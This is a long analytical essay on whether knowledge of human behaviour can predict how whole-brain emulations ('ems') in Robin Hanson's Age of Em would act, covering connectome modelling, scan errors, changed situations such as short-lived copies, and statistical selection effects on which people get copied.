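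A mouse has about 70 million neurons, and nobody has modelled its whole brain. In 2020 Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute built a detailed model of about 52,000 neurons in the visual cortex and surrounded them with 179,000 simpler ones, for a total of about a third of 1% of the brain's neurons. They showed the model moving stripes and compared its neurons' firing rates, and the directions of movement they responded to most, with recordings from live mice. Other experiments later confirmed some of the model's predictions about wiring. In 2023, however, Rimehaug and colleagues found that the flow of current in the model did not match the recordings. They improved the match by changing connection strengths and adding feedback from other brain areas.

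Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial neural network, without using the wiring, on 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice. It learned to predict how those neurons would respond to videos the mice had not seen. By the review's definitions, this is closer to a simulation than an emulation. The network had a core shared across eight mice and separate parts for each animal, and it did better than networks trained on one mouse at a time. So much of what it learned was true of mice in general.

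Shiu's team must also have tested their fly model's predictions on flies other than the one that was mapped, because mapping a connectome requires killing the animal and slicing up its brain. This limits what these results can tell us about ems. The model's success suggests that wiring captures much of what flies have in common. To infer that an em would behave like the particular person it was copied from, we would need a model that also captures what makes one individual different from another. Even in worms of the same age and sex, 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ, and nobody knows how much those differences affect a model.

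A direct test would record an animal's brain activity and behaviour, map its connectome, and check whether the resulting model predicts that animal better than it predicts others of its species. Zanichelli and colleagues call such paired data exceptionally rare, but they expected the connectome of one young zebrafish within about a year. Researchers had already recorded some 70,000 of that fish's neurons over two hours.

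Current practice also suggests which way early ems might err. BAAIWorm's builders checked five neurons against electrical recordings and chose settings for the rest by grouping similar neurons. If em makers similarly used typical human values for whatever they couldn't measure, their errors would pull each em towards the human average. The em of an unusually docile worker might then be less docile than the worker. Such errors would weaken the individual inference but help the population inference.

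Researchers are much further from copying a human. The largest piece of human brain they have mapped in enough detail to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre, and they have fully checked only 104 of its neurons. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a full human emulation a few decades away.

### Mandelbaum's objections

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, in *Everything and More* (2022), doubts that a wiring diagram contains enough information to reproduce a mind. Some of his arguments concern behaviour, and others concern only experience.

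Mandelbaum argues that a copy of someone's wiring might turn out a "sickly sloth" even if the original was full of energy, because brain chemistry also affects behaviour. Dopamine, serotonin and many other chemicals can change how a neuron fires, or switch a whole circuit on or off, without changing any connections. In *C. elegans* they act on every neuron and synapse. Hormones such as testosterone affect aggression, and drugs can make people sleepy, calm or excited within minutes, probably without changing the wiring.

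The evidence from worms supports him, and the traits he lists matter to the dispute between Hanson and Caplan. Whether ems would be driven or placid, defiant or docile, depends partly on chemistry that a wiring diagram leaves out. An em with faulty chemistry might do well on reasoning tests and still have a different temperament from its original.

However, Hanson's method copies more than the wiring. It also needs the state of each unit and a model of how each type of cell responds, which would have to include responses to hormones. Mandelbaum answers that emulation looked promising because it seemed to need little knowledge of the brain. The finer the details that matter, the more the makers must find out and record, and if every molecule mattered, emulation might be impossible.

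That is a good reason to expect ems later, or never, but it doesn't show that ems would behave differently from their originals if they were built. There are also many levels of detail between a wiring diagram and a complete list of molecules. Linssen and Koene report that Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap considered eleven levels, from individual molecules up to whole populations of neurons. A model might, for example, track the concentration of dopamine in each small region without following every molecule. Nobody knows whether that would be enough, and it is a central and unresolved question which details are necessary, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

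Mandelbaum's second argument starts from what he calls the biological theory of consciousness, which holds that only systems with the right biology have experiences. The philosopher Ned Block defends this theory. His evidence includes an experiment in which people briefly see twelve letters in three rows. If the experimenter then points to any one row, they can name three or four letters from it, but if asked for as many letters as possible from the whole display, they still name only three or four. Block infers that people consciously see all twelve letters although they can report only a few, so being conscious of something can't just mean being able to report it. Mandelbaum claims only that the theory is one of the few serious candidates, not that it is true. If it is true, an em might have no visual experience, but a forecaster would still have no reason to expect it to name different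 letters than the original person would.

Mandelbaum's third argument is that an em that felt nothing might have no desires, since wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, and that without desires it would do nothing. But he also assumes, for the sake of argument, that mental events are physical and that a computer could compute anything that happens in the brain. On that assumption, the earlier point about consciousness applies to desire too. A faithful em of the lawyer would pick up the lease and read it, whether or not we called that wanting to work. An em that sat idle would be a bad copy, which is the same problem that brain chemistry raised.

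Mandelbaum also considers the view that thinking depends on having a body and surroundings. He regards this as a small obstacle, because anyone able to copy a brain could also provide inputs, outputs and some objects to interact with.

### Errors that every copy shares

If an em has a fault from its scan, every copy made from it will have the same fault. Linssen and Koene give the example of software that misses some of the synapses in a scan. Researchers think these connections between cells store memories, so leaving some out could erase or distort the person's memories. The em might not notice, since people don't usually notice when they've lost a memory.

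Makers could find more of these mistakes by spending more on checking. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that put the cost of imaging a mouse's whole brain at $200–300 million and of having people check the tracing at $7–21 billion. AI has since made checking far cheaper. But Linssen and Koene point out that accuracy improves less and less as processing continues, so makers will stop at some point and leave some errors in.

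Small errors of this kind would be very hard to detect in a single em. Suppose the lawyer agrees to some request 70% of the time and a fault in the scan lowers her em's rate to 68%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, we would have to watch each of them make the decision about 8,400 times. That would be impractical, especially for the lawyer, who would have to be tested before her brain was scanned. Yet each time a clan of a million such ems faced the request, the fault would cause about 20,000 more refusals.

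Averaging over many clans removes some of these errors but not all. Split the error for each clan into two parts, so that $q_i - p_i = m + s_i$. Here $s_i$ comes from the scan of person $i$, and $m$ comes from the makers' methods and is the same for everyone. The error in a forecast about all ems is then

$$m + \sum_i w_i s_i .$$

If there are a thousand clans of equal size, and their scanning errors are independent and typically about five percentage points in either direction, the errors will almost cancel out, and their average will typically be about $5/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.16 points. The errors would not cancel within an occupation that one clan dominates, as the lawyer's clan does in Hanson's example, so an error in scanning one brain could change the habits of a whole profession.

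The error $m$ doesn't shrink as the number of clans grows. Linssen and Koene describe how it could arise. A computer simulates a brain in small time steps, and if the steps are too long, neurons can start to fire in unison when they shouldn't. This fault would affect every em that ran on the same software. So would a poor model of how cells respond to a hormone, which might make all ems a little more anxious or passive than their originals.

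Copying also makes some faults easier to find. If a flaw gives an em a 1 in 1,000 chance of a breakdown in each year of its own time, a single em might run for centuries of that time before breaking down. But if its makers ran 3,000 copies for a year, they would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one breakdown. At a thousand times human speed, that year would take less than nine hours.

Testing works for breakdowns because anyone can recognise one without knowing what the original was like. It is much less useful for finding out whether an em is slightly colder or less loyal than the original, because the makers could run as many copies as they liked but would have only limited records of the original to compare them with. Employers might not even want to correct such a change, since they would be paying for good work and would probably keep a scanning error that made a lawyer more diligent.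 Their tests would weed out mad and incompetent ems but let through many competent ones that differed slightly from their originals.

A shared error does much less harm when we use one em to predict another. If a faulty scan makes the lawyer's em more patient than she was, all the copies will be more patient too, and anyone who has worked with a few of them will know what to expect from the next. So once the first ems exist, a clan's earlier copies will be better evidence about its later ones than the original is.

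## When an emulated mind's situation is similar to a human one

Even a perfectly faithful em would spend much of its life in circumstances unlike any its original had known, so the argument from copying also depends on whether what leads humans to do X would still be present for ems.

### What changes for an em

Hanson describes at least seven large changes. For each, the table lists one forecast that the change puts in doubt and one that it hardly affects.

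| Change | What the em would meet | Forecast in doubt | Forecast hardly affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual surroundings | Offices and homes that look and feel real, where nobody can hit anyone | How ems react to physical danger | How they treat colleagues |
| No biological body | No illness, and no need to eat or clean | How they spend their evenings | Whether dull work bores them |
| Running speed | A typical speed a thousand times that of humans | How far they travel | How they talk to others at the same speed |
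| Exact copies | Others with the same memories up to the moment of copying | Whom they envy or trust | How well they do a familiar task |
| Near-subsistence wages | Pay that barely covers the cost of running | How much leisure they take | Whether they enjoy a joke |
| Scheduled endings | Copies made for one task, then ended or retired | How hard they work in the last hour | What they know when they start |
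| Suspicion of a test | Simulations that they can't tell from reality | What they do when nobody seems to be watching | What they do in front of the boss |

So an em's situation can be similar to a human one for one forecast and different for another. Suppose the contract lawyer's em is reading a lease in a virtual office at a thousand times human speed. To predict whether it will notice a missing clause, we can treat its situation as that of any lawyer at a desk. But its situation is nothing like a human lawyer's if we want to predict whether it will fly out to see a client, because a one-hour flight would feel like six weeks. Counting the features the two lives share doesn't help with either forecast.

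### How findings carry over to new settings

Philosophers of science have studied this problem in medicine and social policy, where researchers want to apply what they learn in one setting to another. Daniel Steel points out in *Across the Boundaries* (2008) that to know whether rats are a good guide to a chemical's effects on people, we seem to need to know those effects already, which would make studying rats unnecessary. He proposes working out how the chemical acts in rats, step by step, and then comparing rats with people only at the steps where they are likely to differ in ways that matter. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a poison from mould on nuts and grain that causes liver cancer in rats but seldom in mice. Researchers compared how rat, mouse and human livers process the poison and found that human livers are more like those of rats.

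Steel's comparison is easier for ems. If the copy is faithful, the steps inside the brain are the same as in the human, so a forecaster only has to compare what reaches the brain and what the em can do in response.

Predictions can fail even when two situations seem similar. In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie describe a project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that gave food to underfed children and taught their mothers about nutrition. It worked well, but a similar project in Bangladesh did little good. In many Bangladeshi households the men did the shopping and the mother-in-law ran the kitchen, so teaching the mother didn't change what the child ate. Cartwright and Hardie use the term "support factors" for the conditions a project needs in order to work, such as the mother's control over her child's food. These are easy to overlook where they are always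 present.

Caplan made a similar objection to Hanson's use of research on motivation, which mostly covers workers who are free to quit. Hanson complained that this meant dismissing large literatures because few of the studies explicitly include slaves. Caplan is right that freedom to quit could be a support factor, but it matters for only some of the findings, such as the finding that harsh bosses lose their staff. Tired people make mistakes whether or not they are free to quit.

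Psychologists have also argued for decades about how much behaviour depends on the person and how much on the situation. In 1968 Walter Mischel reported that the correlation between how people behave in one situation and how they behave in another is seldom above about 0.3. Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that single acts are a poor measure and that averages over many occasions are far more stable. If single acts correlate at 0.3, the standard formula for the correlation between two averages, each over 20 occasions, gives

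$$\frac{20 \times 0.3}{1 + 19 \times 0.3} \approx 0.9 .$$

This makes it easier to forecast a clan's general habits from its original's, but the formula applies only when both sets of occasions come from the same range of situations. Much of an em's life would fall outside the range of situations its original encountered.

A change of situation can also shift the behaviour of a whole group. In the early 1960s, Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. When the experimenter was in the room, 65% continued to the highest level. When he gave his orders by telephone, fewer than a quarter of similar volunteers did. Moving the experimenter out of the room is a smaller change than any in the table, so even perfect copies of typical people might behave in untypical ways.

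Mischel later worked with Yuichi Shoda on children at a summer camp and found that each child had a stable pattern of reacting to particular situations. One child might regularly lash out when an adult warned them but not when other children teased them, and another might do the reverse. An em would inherit all of its original's patterns, including reactions to situations the original never met. Even someone who knew the original's life well could not learn about those reactions from it.

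We can turn these ideas into a test by asking whether the mechanism behind a behaviour would still operate in ems. To answer that, we have to work out what triggers the behaviour in humans, whether ems would encounter the same trigger, and whether anything new would counteract it.

People gather in cities partly because it is quick to meet there, and ems that run fast enough would have the same reason to live close together. Hanson expects ems to crowd into a few enormous cities, while Caplan asked whether virtual beings wouldn't lose most of their social reasons to live near others. Caplan's doubt is a good one for ems that run at human speed. Someone who reacts in a tenth of a second won't notice a shorter delay, and in that time light can travel 15,000 km and back, so these ems could chat across most of the planet. An em running a thousand times faster would notice delays a thousand times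 shorter, and Hanson reckons that it would have to be within 15 km of the others to talk without a noticeable delay.

### Long hours and rest breaks

The forecast 12-hour working day is close to what people have worked in the past. Hanson cites working weeks of 68 to 75 hours from around 1820 to 1850.

Low pay was one reason for those hours, and it would affect ems even more directly. An em has to pay for its hardware whenever it runs, including while it sleeps. If an hour's work pays for $k$ hours of running, the em must work $24/k$ hours a day to keep running. When $k$ is 2, that is 12 hours. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to no more than about four times the cost of hardware, which would mean working at least about six hours a day. Speed makes no difference, because a faster em earns more per calendar hour but its hardware costs proportionally more.

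In some ways an em would have an easier time than those workers. A man who worked 72 hours a week and slept for 56 had 40 left for meals, washing, getting to work and everything else, whereas an em could spend nearly all of those 40 hours as it liked. But the workers' example is evidence only that people can work such long hours, not that they are content to. In 1835 workers across Philadelphia went on strike for a ten-hour day, and won it. Hanson's further claim that ems would love their jobs needs other support, such as employers choosing to copy people who love theirs.

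Rest breaks are a good case for the test because the need for them arises mostly in the brain. Alexander, on his blog Slate Star Codex, quotes figures from Hanson's book: mental performance falls by about 0.1% for each minute of work and recovers by about 1% for each minute of rest. An hour's work therefore lowers performance by about 6%, and six minutes of rest restore it. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson added that the gains from breaks don't seem to depend much on how motivated the worker is, so an eager em would need them as much as a reluctant one. Emulation would remove any tiredness that comes from a sore back but keep the tiredness that arises in the brain.

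But employers could avoid giving tired ems breaks. Alexander imagines a surgeon's em that gets a good night's sleep before its employer copies it. The employer lets a copy operate until it tires, deletes it after the operation and starts another from the same rested state. Hanson himself used the fatigue figures to predict that many spurs would last about an hour, and they would hardly need a break in that time. So we can be fairly confident that ems would get tired, but much less confident that they would take breaks.

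### Twins and soldiers

Identical twins are a partial precedent for clans. Nancy Segal and Scott Hershberger reported in 1999 that identical twins cooperated more than fraternal twins in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other. If they cooperated because they were alike and each could guess what the other would do, then members of a clan should cooperate even more. But twins may also be loyal because they grew up together, which two copies wouldn't have done, even though they would remember the same childhood.

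An em might also have a million copies, and some of them would want the same job. Hanson seems to see the difficulty, because his summary of the book says he expects clans to discourage their members from competing and to bond better if members avoid meeting directly. Few people would advise twins to avoid meeting so that they bond better. The human evidence gives much stronger support to Hanson's view that copies would find each other predictable than to his view that they would trust each other.

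Soldiers who go into battle expecting to die are a partial precedent for spurs. In a 1948 study of the German army in the Second World War, Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz concluded that soldiers kept fighting mainly out of loyalty to the few comrades around them, rather than out of political conviction. A spur might likewise finish its task for the sake of its teammates, since Hanson expects firms to copy whole teams together. However, even a soldier in a desperate position can hope to survive, unlike a spur that is due to end. But a spur, unlike a dead soldier, leaves behind someone who shares all its memories and plans except for those of the last hour or so.

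Hanson thought this second difference would matter more. In a passage that the newsletter Exolymph (2016) quotes, he wrote that uploaded soldiers with recent backups "needn't fear death". They might have less reason to fear it, but fear doesn't always depend on reasons. People who step onto a glass floor at the top of a tower know it will hold them, and many are frightened anyway. An em soldier's brain would react to explosions as its original's did, whether or not the soldier had a backup.

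### The spur that ends after an hour

No human has ever agreed to stop existing in an hour because a copy would carry on. Suppose the lawyer's em splits off a spur at nine o'clock to check a lease, and the spur is due to end at ten. Both remember deciding to do this.

In the book's opening chapters, Hanson writes that ems in the top clans would ask "Do I want to remember this?" rather than "Should I die?" In his talk *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, he says a short-term copy could hate being a creature with a short life, or it could see itself as part of a larger creature that won't remember this part. He expects ems to take the second attitude because it would help them get along.

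Hanson compares ending a spur to going to a party and forgetting it afterwards. The blog Nintil rejected the comparison, even granting Hanson's view of personal identity. People do accept forgetting. Patients who take the sedative midazolam before a minor procedure can often follow instructions during it but remember little or nothing later, and few seem to dread its end. But the patient goes home afterwards, whereas a spur would know that the mind that continues is the one it was copied from, which is already elsewhere having different experiences.

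The test from the last few cases gives a mixed result here, because people resist death for several reasons. They fear pain and immediate danger, but a spur would face neither. They don't want to abandon their families and work, but a spur would leave these with another em who cares about them just as much. They also want to go on living and experiencing things themselves, and nobody knows whether a spur would count the other em's future as its own.

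People who have thought about similar cases disagree. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, writes in *What counts as death*, on Cold Takes, that it would be "totally fine" if someone vaporised him and made a copy elsewhere. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2020, about 35% thought a person would survive a machine that destroys the body and builds a duplicate from new matter, and about 40% thought the person would die. Answers about an imaginary machine are a poor guide to what people would do at five minutes to ten. In the earlier notation, a faithful em has $q_i \approx p_i$, but that doesn't help us if we have no idea what $p_i$ is.

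In *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book for Reason, Ronald Bailey doubted that copies would submit without resisting. Each would be fully aware and have its own identity, so he saw "a huge potential source of conflict". But he added that a spur would have only as much energy and computing time as its task required, which would leave a rebel little chance to work out how to escape.

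Bailey's second point is good evidence that spurs would end on time, since that depends mainly on whoever controls the hardware. It is much weaker evidence that they would do good work until then. A spur that spent its hour in despair or writing letters would still end at ten, without having checked the lease. Nobody could motivate it with a reward or the threat of dismissal after ten, because it would have ended by then. Hanson's economy needs spurs to work willingly, and willingness is the attitude for which we have the least evidence.

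Karnofsky, in *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, imagines such a conversation. Someone makes a temporary copy to write half of a report, and the copy wakes up in a hotel room, horrified to find that it is the temporary one. The other version reminds it that they both signed up for this, compares ending to an ordinary night's sleep, and points out that refusing would only mean missing the deadline, since the copy would end that night anyway. When the copy still objects, it gets two better offers. It can do the work and then retire to a slower community, or stay at full speed provided neither of them ever makes a temporary copy again.

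Karnofsky's sketch is fiction, but it shows how someone could agree beforehand and still be unwilling afterwards. The copy complains that it had pictured itself as the permanent one, and an em's own memories would encourage that mistake. If an em makes one spur a day for ten years, it will remember about 3,650 splits, and it will have carried on after every one. The spurs are gone, along with whatever they learned from being spurs. So an em could become more relaxed about making spurs even though its memories had not prepared it to be one.

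Retirement would make the spur's situation more familiar, since people do retire and move away from their friends. But it might be less generous than it sounds. An em that slows from a thousand times human speed to human speed costs a thousandth as much to run per day. If the em era lasts two calendar years, as Hanson thinks it might, the retired em can count on experiencing at most two years before the next upheaval. If it slows by another factor of a thousand to save money, it can count on less than 18 hours.

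### Foragers, farmers and factory workers

Hanson's broader defence is that people have already lived through enormous changes with much the same minds. By his figures, most foragers lived in bands of 20 to 50 and most farmers in communities of 500 to 2,000, while most people now live in urban regions of 100,000 to 10 million. He thinks new habits come less from moral progress than from "people adapting to new situations". Farming, for instance, required hard work, conformity and respect for rank, and he argues that people have drifted back towards foragers' values as they have grown richer. Since ems would be poor, he expects their values to be closer to farmers' values.

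In his reply to Caplan, Hanson added that people in rich countries accept far more open ranking and domination at work than most foragers or farmers would have, yet we still understand those earlier people by analogy with ourselves.

This is good evidence that minds like ours can live in very different ways and remain intelligible. But it is easier to understand people after the fact than to predict them. In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that people would have more children whenever they had more to eat, and in farming societies the rich did tend to have more children. In industrial societies, births fell as incomes rose. Hanson attributes this fall partly to new ideas about status that spread through schools and the mass media. Malthus reasoned from a well-established fact about humans, and the people he was wrong about had brains like his. His prediction failed because he didn't foresee how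 their situation would change.

Hanson's examples also vary less than they seem to. They include only two changes of era, and foragers, farmers and factory workers all had one body and one life and never met a copy of themselves. History is therefore a better guide to how poverty or crowding would affect ems than to how copying would.

Caplan thinks Hanson exaggerates how much people have changed. In his review, Caplan wrote that he sees "a largely constant human nature". He said that Shakespeare's characters seem more credible to him than those in modern fiction, and that ancient Roman historians make more sense than modern ones. Hanson answered that this was a tiny point in his introduction, and that it seemed to conflict with Caplan's other claim, that ems would be nothing like typical humans.

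On the question of situations, the constancy of human nature supports Hanson. If we can still understand the people of ancient Rome and Elizabethan London, then the ways minds respond to the world have survived great changes in it, and many of them would probably survive a move to virtual offices and low wages. Caplan's position is also consistent, because human nature could be constant in the sense that every society contains the same range of people, from the meek to the rebellious, and employers could still choose to copy only the meek.

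Caplan can't use constancy as a reason to expect docile ems. He quotes the Roman playwright Terence, "I am human, I consider nothing human alien to me," but the line comes from a comedy in which a slave cheats the man who speaks it out of a large sum of money.

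## The objection that a few hand-picked people are not typical humans

Caplan objects that employers would copy only a few people, chosen for unusual qualities, so facts about typical humans do not apply to ems. He took the premise from Hanson, noting on Bet On It that Hanson keeps describing the originals as a "tiny hand-picked sub-sample" of humanity.

Hand-picking the originals and having only a few of them cause different errors. If employers hand-pick the originals, the result will tend to be biased, meaning that the share of ems who behave in a given way differs from the human share in a particular direction. If there are few originals, the share could be too high or too low by chance, even if employers chose them at random. Copying more people would reduce the chance error but do little about the bias.

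A very slight bias is enough to ruin a forecast. Suppose employers copy $n$ people out of $N$, and every original has equally many faithful copies living in the same situation. The error in the population inference is then exactly

$$\text{share of ems doing X} - \text{share of humans doing X} = \rho\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} .$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how much humans vary in whether they do X (it is 0.5 if half of them do), and $\rho$ is the correlation, across all humans, between doing X and being an original. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng used this identity in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018) to explain how very large polls could be wrong about the 2016 US presidential election.

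The ratio of 8 billion humans to 1,000 originals has a square root of about 2,800. If half of all humans do X, a correlation of 0.00014 between doing X and being chosen makes the forecast wrong by 20 percentage points. If employers drew names at random, the correlation would typically be about 0.00001 and the error less than two points. So Caplan needs only a faint connection between X and whatever employers care about, even if they don't care about X itself.

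### How few people employers would copy

Hanson expects a thousand clans to earn most of the wages, and he gave Horgan a figure of a few hundred people. Bailey reported in Reason that only a few hundred people, or perhaps a thousand, would have their brains uploaded at all. That is a stronger claim, because Hanson's figures leave room for any number of smaller clans to share the remaining wages.

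Hanson expects so few partly because of productivity, but he also thinks the big clans would each go by a single name, such as "John", know one another very well, and discriminate against rarer clans. Somebody almost as good as the thousandth original might then find no work because nobody knew what to expect from her copies.

The comparison with billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists is about right numerically. A thousand people out of 8 billion is one in 8 million, and the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires are one in 2.7 million.

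No established theory leads to the figure of 1,000. Caplan complained, in a passage Hanson reprinted, that there is "absolutely no simple standard academic theory" of who would become an em. But the exact number matters less than how employers choose and whom they choose from.

### How selection shifts other traits

Suppose employers could rank everyone by how productive their ems would be, and copied everybody above a cutoff. If productivity follows a bell curve, a cutoff one standard deviation above average would select about one person in six, and a cutoff two standard deviations above would select about one in 44.

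If the cutoff is $z$ standard deviations above average, the people beyond it have an average of

$$i = \frac{\varphi(z)}{1-\Phi(z)},$$

where $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff and $1-\Phi(z)$ is the fraction of people beyond it. Greene, in *Greene Chapter 19*, part of an econometrics textbook, gives this formula. Employers who select for productivity also select, without meaning to, for anything that goes with it. If some other trait has a correlation of $r$ with productivity, the average original differs from the average human on that trait by

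$$r \times i \text{ standard deviations,}$$

and the originals keep a fraction

$$1 - r^2\, i\,(i-z)$$

of the human variance. Both results appear in *Lecture 10*, a set of university notes on econometrics. Animal breeders use the same arithmetic. Van Grevenhof, Van Arendonk and Bijma (2012), in *Response to genomic selection*, write $k$ for the quantity $i(i-z)$ and put it between 0.7 and 0.9 in most breeding programmes.

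For the top 1,000 out of 8 billion people, $z$ is about 5.16, $i$ is about 5.3 and $k$ is about 0.97. Now suppose only 100,000 people volunteer for scanning and competition leaves the best 1% with all the work. That is also 1,000 people, but $i$ is only about 2.67. The table shows how another trait changes in each case.

| Correlation with productivity | Average shift, top 1,000 of 8 billion | Originals above the human median | Average shift, top 1% of 100,000 volunteers | Originals above the human median |
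|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 70% | 0.3 | 61% |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 86% | 0.5 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 99.9% | 1.3 | 94% |

A correlation of 0.2 is weak. *The Big Five Personality Dimensions and Job Performance* (Barrick and Mount, 1991) estimated a correlation of about this size between conscientiousness and performance at work, which accounts for only 4% of the variance in performance. An employer who hired the best third of applicants would hardly notice the effect, but hiring only the best one in 8 million people would produce a workforce in which 86% were more conscientious than the median human. A correlation of −0.2 would produce the earlier example, in which 70% of humans do X but only about 30% of the originals do.

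Selection changes a trait's average much more than it narrows its range. If a trait's correlation with productivity is 0.2, the originals keep 96% of the human variance, and even at 0.5 they keep 76%. Only traits very closely tied to productivity would show the "drastic restriction in the range of personality types" that a commenter on one of Hanson's posts expected. On most other traits, the originals would differ from one another almost as much as people in general do, though around a different average.

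Choosing originals for different jobs could even make ems more varied than humans. Suppose a trait has a correlation of 0.2 with performance in the jobs done by half of the originals, and hurts performance just as much in the jobs done by the other half. The two effects cancel on average, so the average em matches the average human on that trait, but the standard deviation among the originals is about 1.45 times the human one. An em society could then have higher proportions of both very outgoing and very withdrawn members than ours.

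Extremely productive people also aren't necessarily extreme in the traits that correlate with productivity. Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, gives the example of basketball. Height helps so much that the average NBA player is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, yet many thousands of American men are taller than that and don't play in the NBA. Lewis explains that if we plot two correlated traits against each other, the points form a rough ellipse with a rounded end instead of a sharp corner, so the person furthest along on one trait is usually not the furthest along on the other. With a correlation of 0.5, only about two of the 1,000 most productive people would also be among the 1,000 highest on the second trait. Employers who wanted both extreme skill and an extreme personality would therefore have to look for the personality separately and accept less skill.

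The bias depends little on how many people employers copy. With a correlation of 0.2, the shift is 1.1 standard deviations whether they copy the top 300 people or the top 1,000, and it would still be 0.8 if they copied a million.

The size of the pool matters more, but a small pool also brings its own bias. A hundred thousand volunteers are one person in 80,000. If people volunteer when their willingness passes some cutoff, the volunteers will average 4.4 standard deviations above the population average in willingness, and a trait with a correlation of 0.2 with willingness will shift by about 0.9 standard deviations before anyone is selected for productivity. A reader reviewing Hanson's book on the website Hardcover similarly argued that people willing to lose their brains in the first scans would probably be unusual in other ways.

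At least at first, employers would also have to guess how productive people's ems would be from what those people had done as humans. If their guesses had a correlation of 0.5 with the truth, the average of a trait that matters only through productivity would shift half as much among the people they chose, by 0.5 standard deviations instead of 1.1. Employers might instead select for traits that make people look productive, such as self-confidence.

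Cattle breeders face a similar problem when they use an animal's genes to predict its value. According to Van Grevenhof and colleagues, these predictions can have a correlation of 0.8 or more with the animals' true values, but only with a large reference population of animals whose genes and performance are both known. Simulated reference populations sometimes exceed 100,000 animals, while some real ones have fewer than 1,000. The makers of the first ems would have no reference population, because nobody would ever have worked as an em. Their choices would improve as they saw the results of competition between clans. So selection for productivity itself would probably be weaker among the earliest ems than among later ones, and the traits that go with it would shift further as the era went on.

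### Why these figures are unreliable at the extremes

All these calculations depend on the doubtful assumptions that productivity follows a bell curve out to five standard deviations and that its relation to other traits stays linear over that range.

In *Boost For Being Best*, a draft passage for the paperback, Hanson calculated that the best of 10 billion people would on average be about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean. But he added that most quantities have more extreme cases than a bell curve predicts, and that employers would want people of certain ages, which shrinks the pool.

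More extreme cases could change which kinds of people reach the top, as well as adding a few geniuses. Suppose that one person in a hundred belongs to a group whose productivity has the same average as everyone else's but a standard deviation 50% larger. Nobody would notice this group in an ordinary survey of workers, yet about 999 of the 1,000 most productive people would come from it. If its members also had unusual attitudes to marriage or religion, the survey would be almost useless for predicting ems' attitudes, since 99% of its data would come from other people.

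Assuming a straight-line relationship is just as risky. In a study of 10,000 workers, the most productive one will usually be less than four standard deviations above average, so a correlation from that study describes people well below the cutoff of 5.16. If a trait made a difference only up to two standard deviations above average, a correlation of about 0.2 among ordinary workers would imply a shift of about 0.4 standard deviations among the originals instead of 1.1.

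Something like this happens with intelligence and pay. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Overall, better-paid men had clearly higher scores. But above about €60,000 a year the average score levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Someone extrapolating from ordinary workers would have expected the top earners to score much higher than they did.

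The usual tests couldn't measure some of the shifts in the table. If people rate themselves from 1 to 5 on a trait, and the average is 3.8 with a standard deviation of 0.6, nobody can score more than two standard deviations above average. A shift to 2.7 standard deviations above average would be off the scale, and it is hard to say how someone with that shift would behave.

So we can predict the direction of a shift much more confidently than its size. If more productive people are somewhat more conscientious throughout the range we can observe, the originals are probably more conscientious than most of us. But we can do little better than guess whether 70% or 95% of them are above the median.

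### How one person's habits could become everyone's

Now suppose that X is unrelated to productivity, so there is no bias, and that half of all suitable people do X. The share of ems who do X could still be well above or below half, because each original either does X or doesn't, and all her copies do the same.

The uncertainty depends on how evenly the clans divide the em population. As before, let $w_i$ be the share of all ems who descend from person $i$. The effective sample size is

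$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is the number of equal clans that would give the same uncertainty. If a fraction $p$ of suitable people do X, the standard error of the share of ems who do it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n_{\text{eff}}}$.

Three hundred equal clans give an effective sample of 300 and a standard error of about 3 percentage points, like that of a small opinion poll. If ten equal clans make up half of all ems and the others are tiny, the squares of the clans' population shares add up to about 10 × 0.05² = 0.025, so the effective sample is about 40 and the standard error about 8 points. A forecaster who said that half of ems would do X would then be off by more than 8 points about one time in three, even without making a mistake.

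Clan sizes could easily be that uneven. City sizes in many countries roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second-largest city is half the size of the largest, the third is a third of it, and so on. If 1,000 clans followed this rule, the effective sample would be 34. With a million clans it would be only about 126, because nearly all the extra clans would be too small to add much to it. Hanson also expects the largest clans to take a growing share of the jobs, which would reduce the effective sample over time.

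Within a single occupation the uncertainty could be far greater. In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson gave the example of training one em to be a good lawyer and then making a billion copies. If four clans held 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the jobs in the legal profession, the effective sample would be 2.4 and the standard error about 32 points. Suppose the lawyer who founded the largest clan always insists on another round of drafting to remove ambiguity from a contract. Her habit would have little effect on a human profession, but among ems it would add a round to six contracts in ten. A forecaster who had studied thousands of human lawyers would have had no way to predict this.

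Dairy farming provides a real example. Farmers bred heavily from Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief, a Holstein bull born in 1962, because his daughters gave so much milk. He had 16,000 daughters and more than two million great-granddaughters. He also carried a harmful mutation that nobody knew about. In 2016 a team including the geneticist Harris Lewin estimated that the mutation had caused about 525,000 miscarriages in cattle worldwide over 35 years, at a cost of some $420 million, which was small compared with the value of the extra milk.

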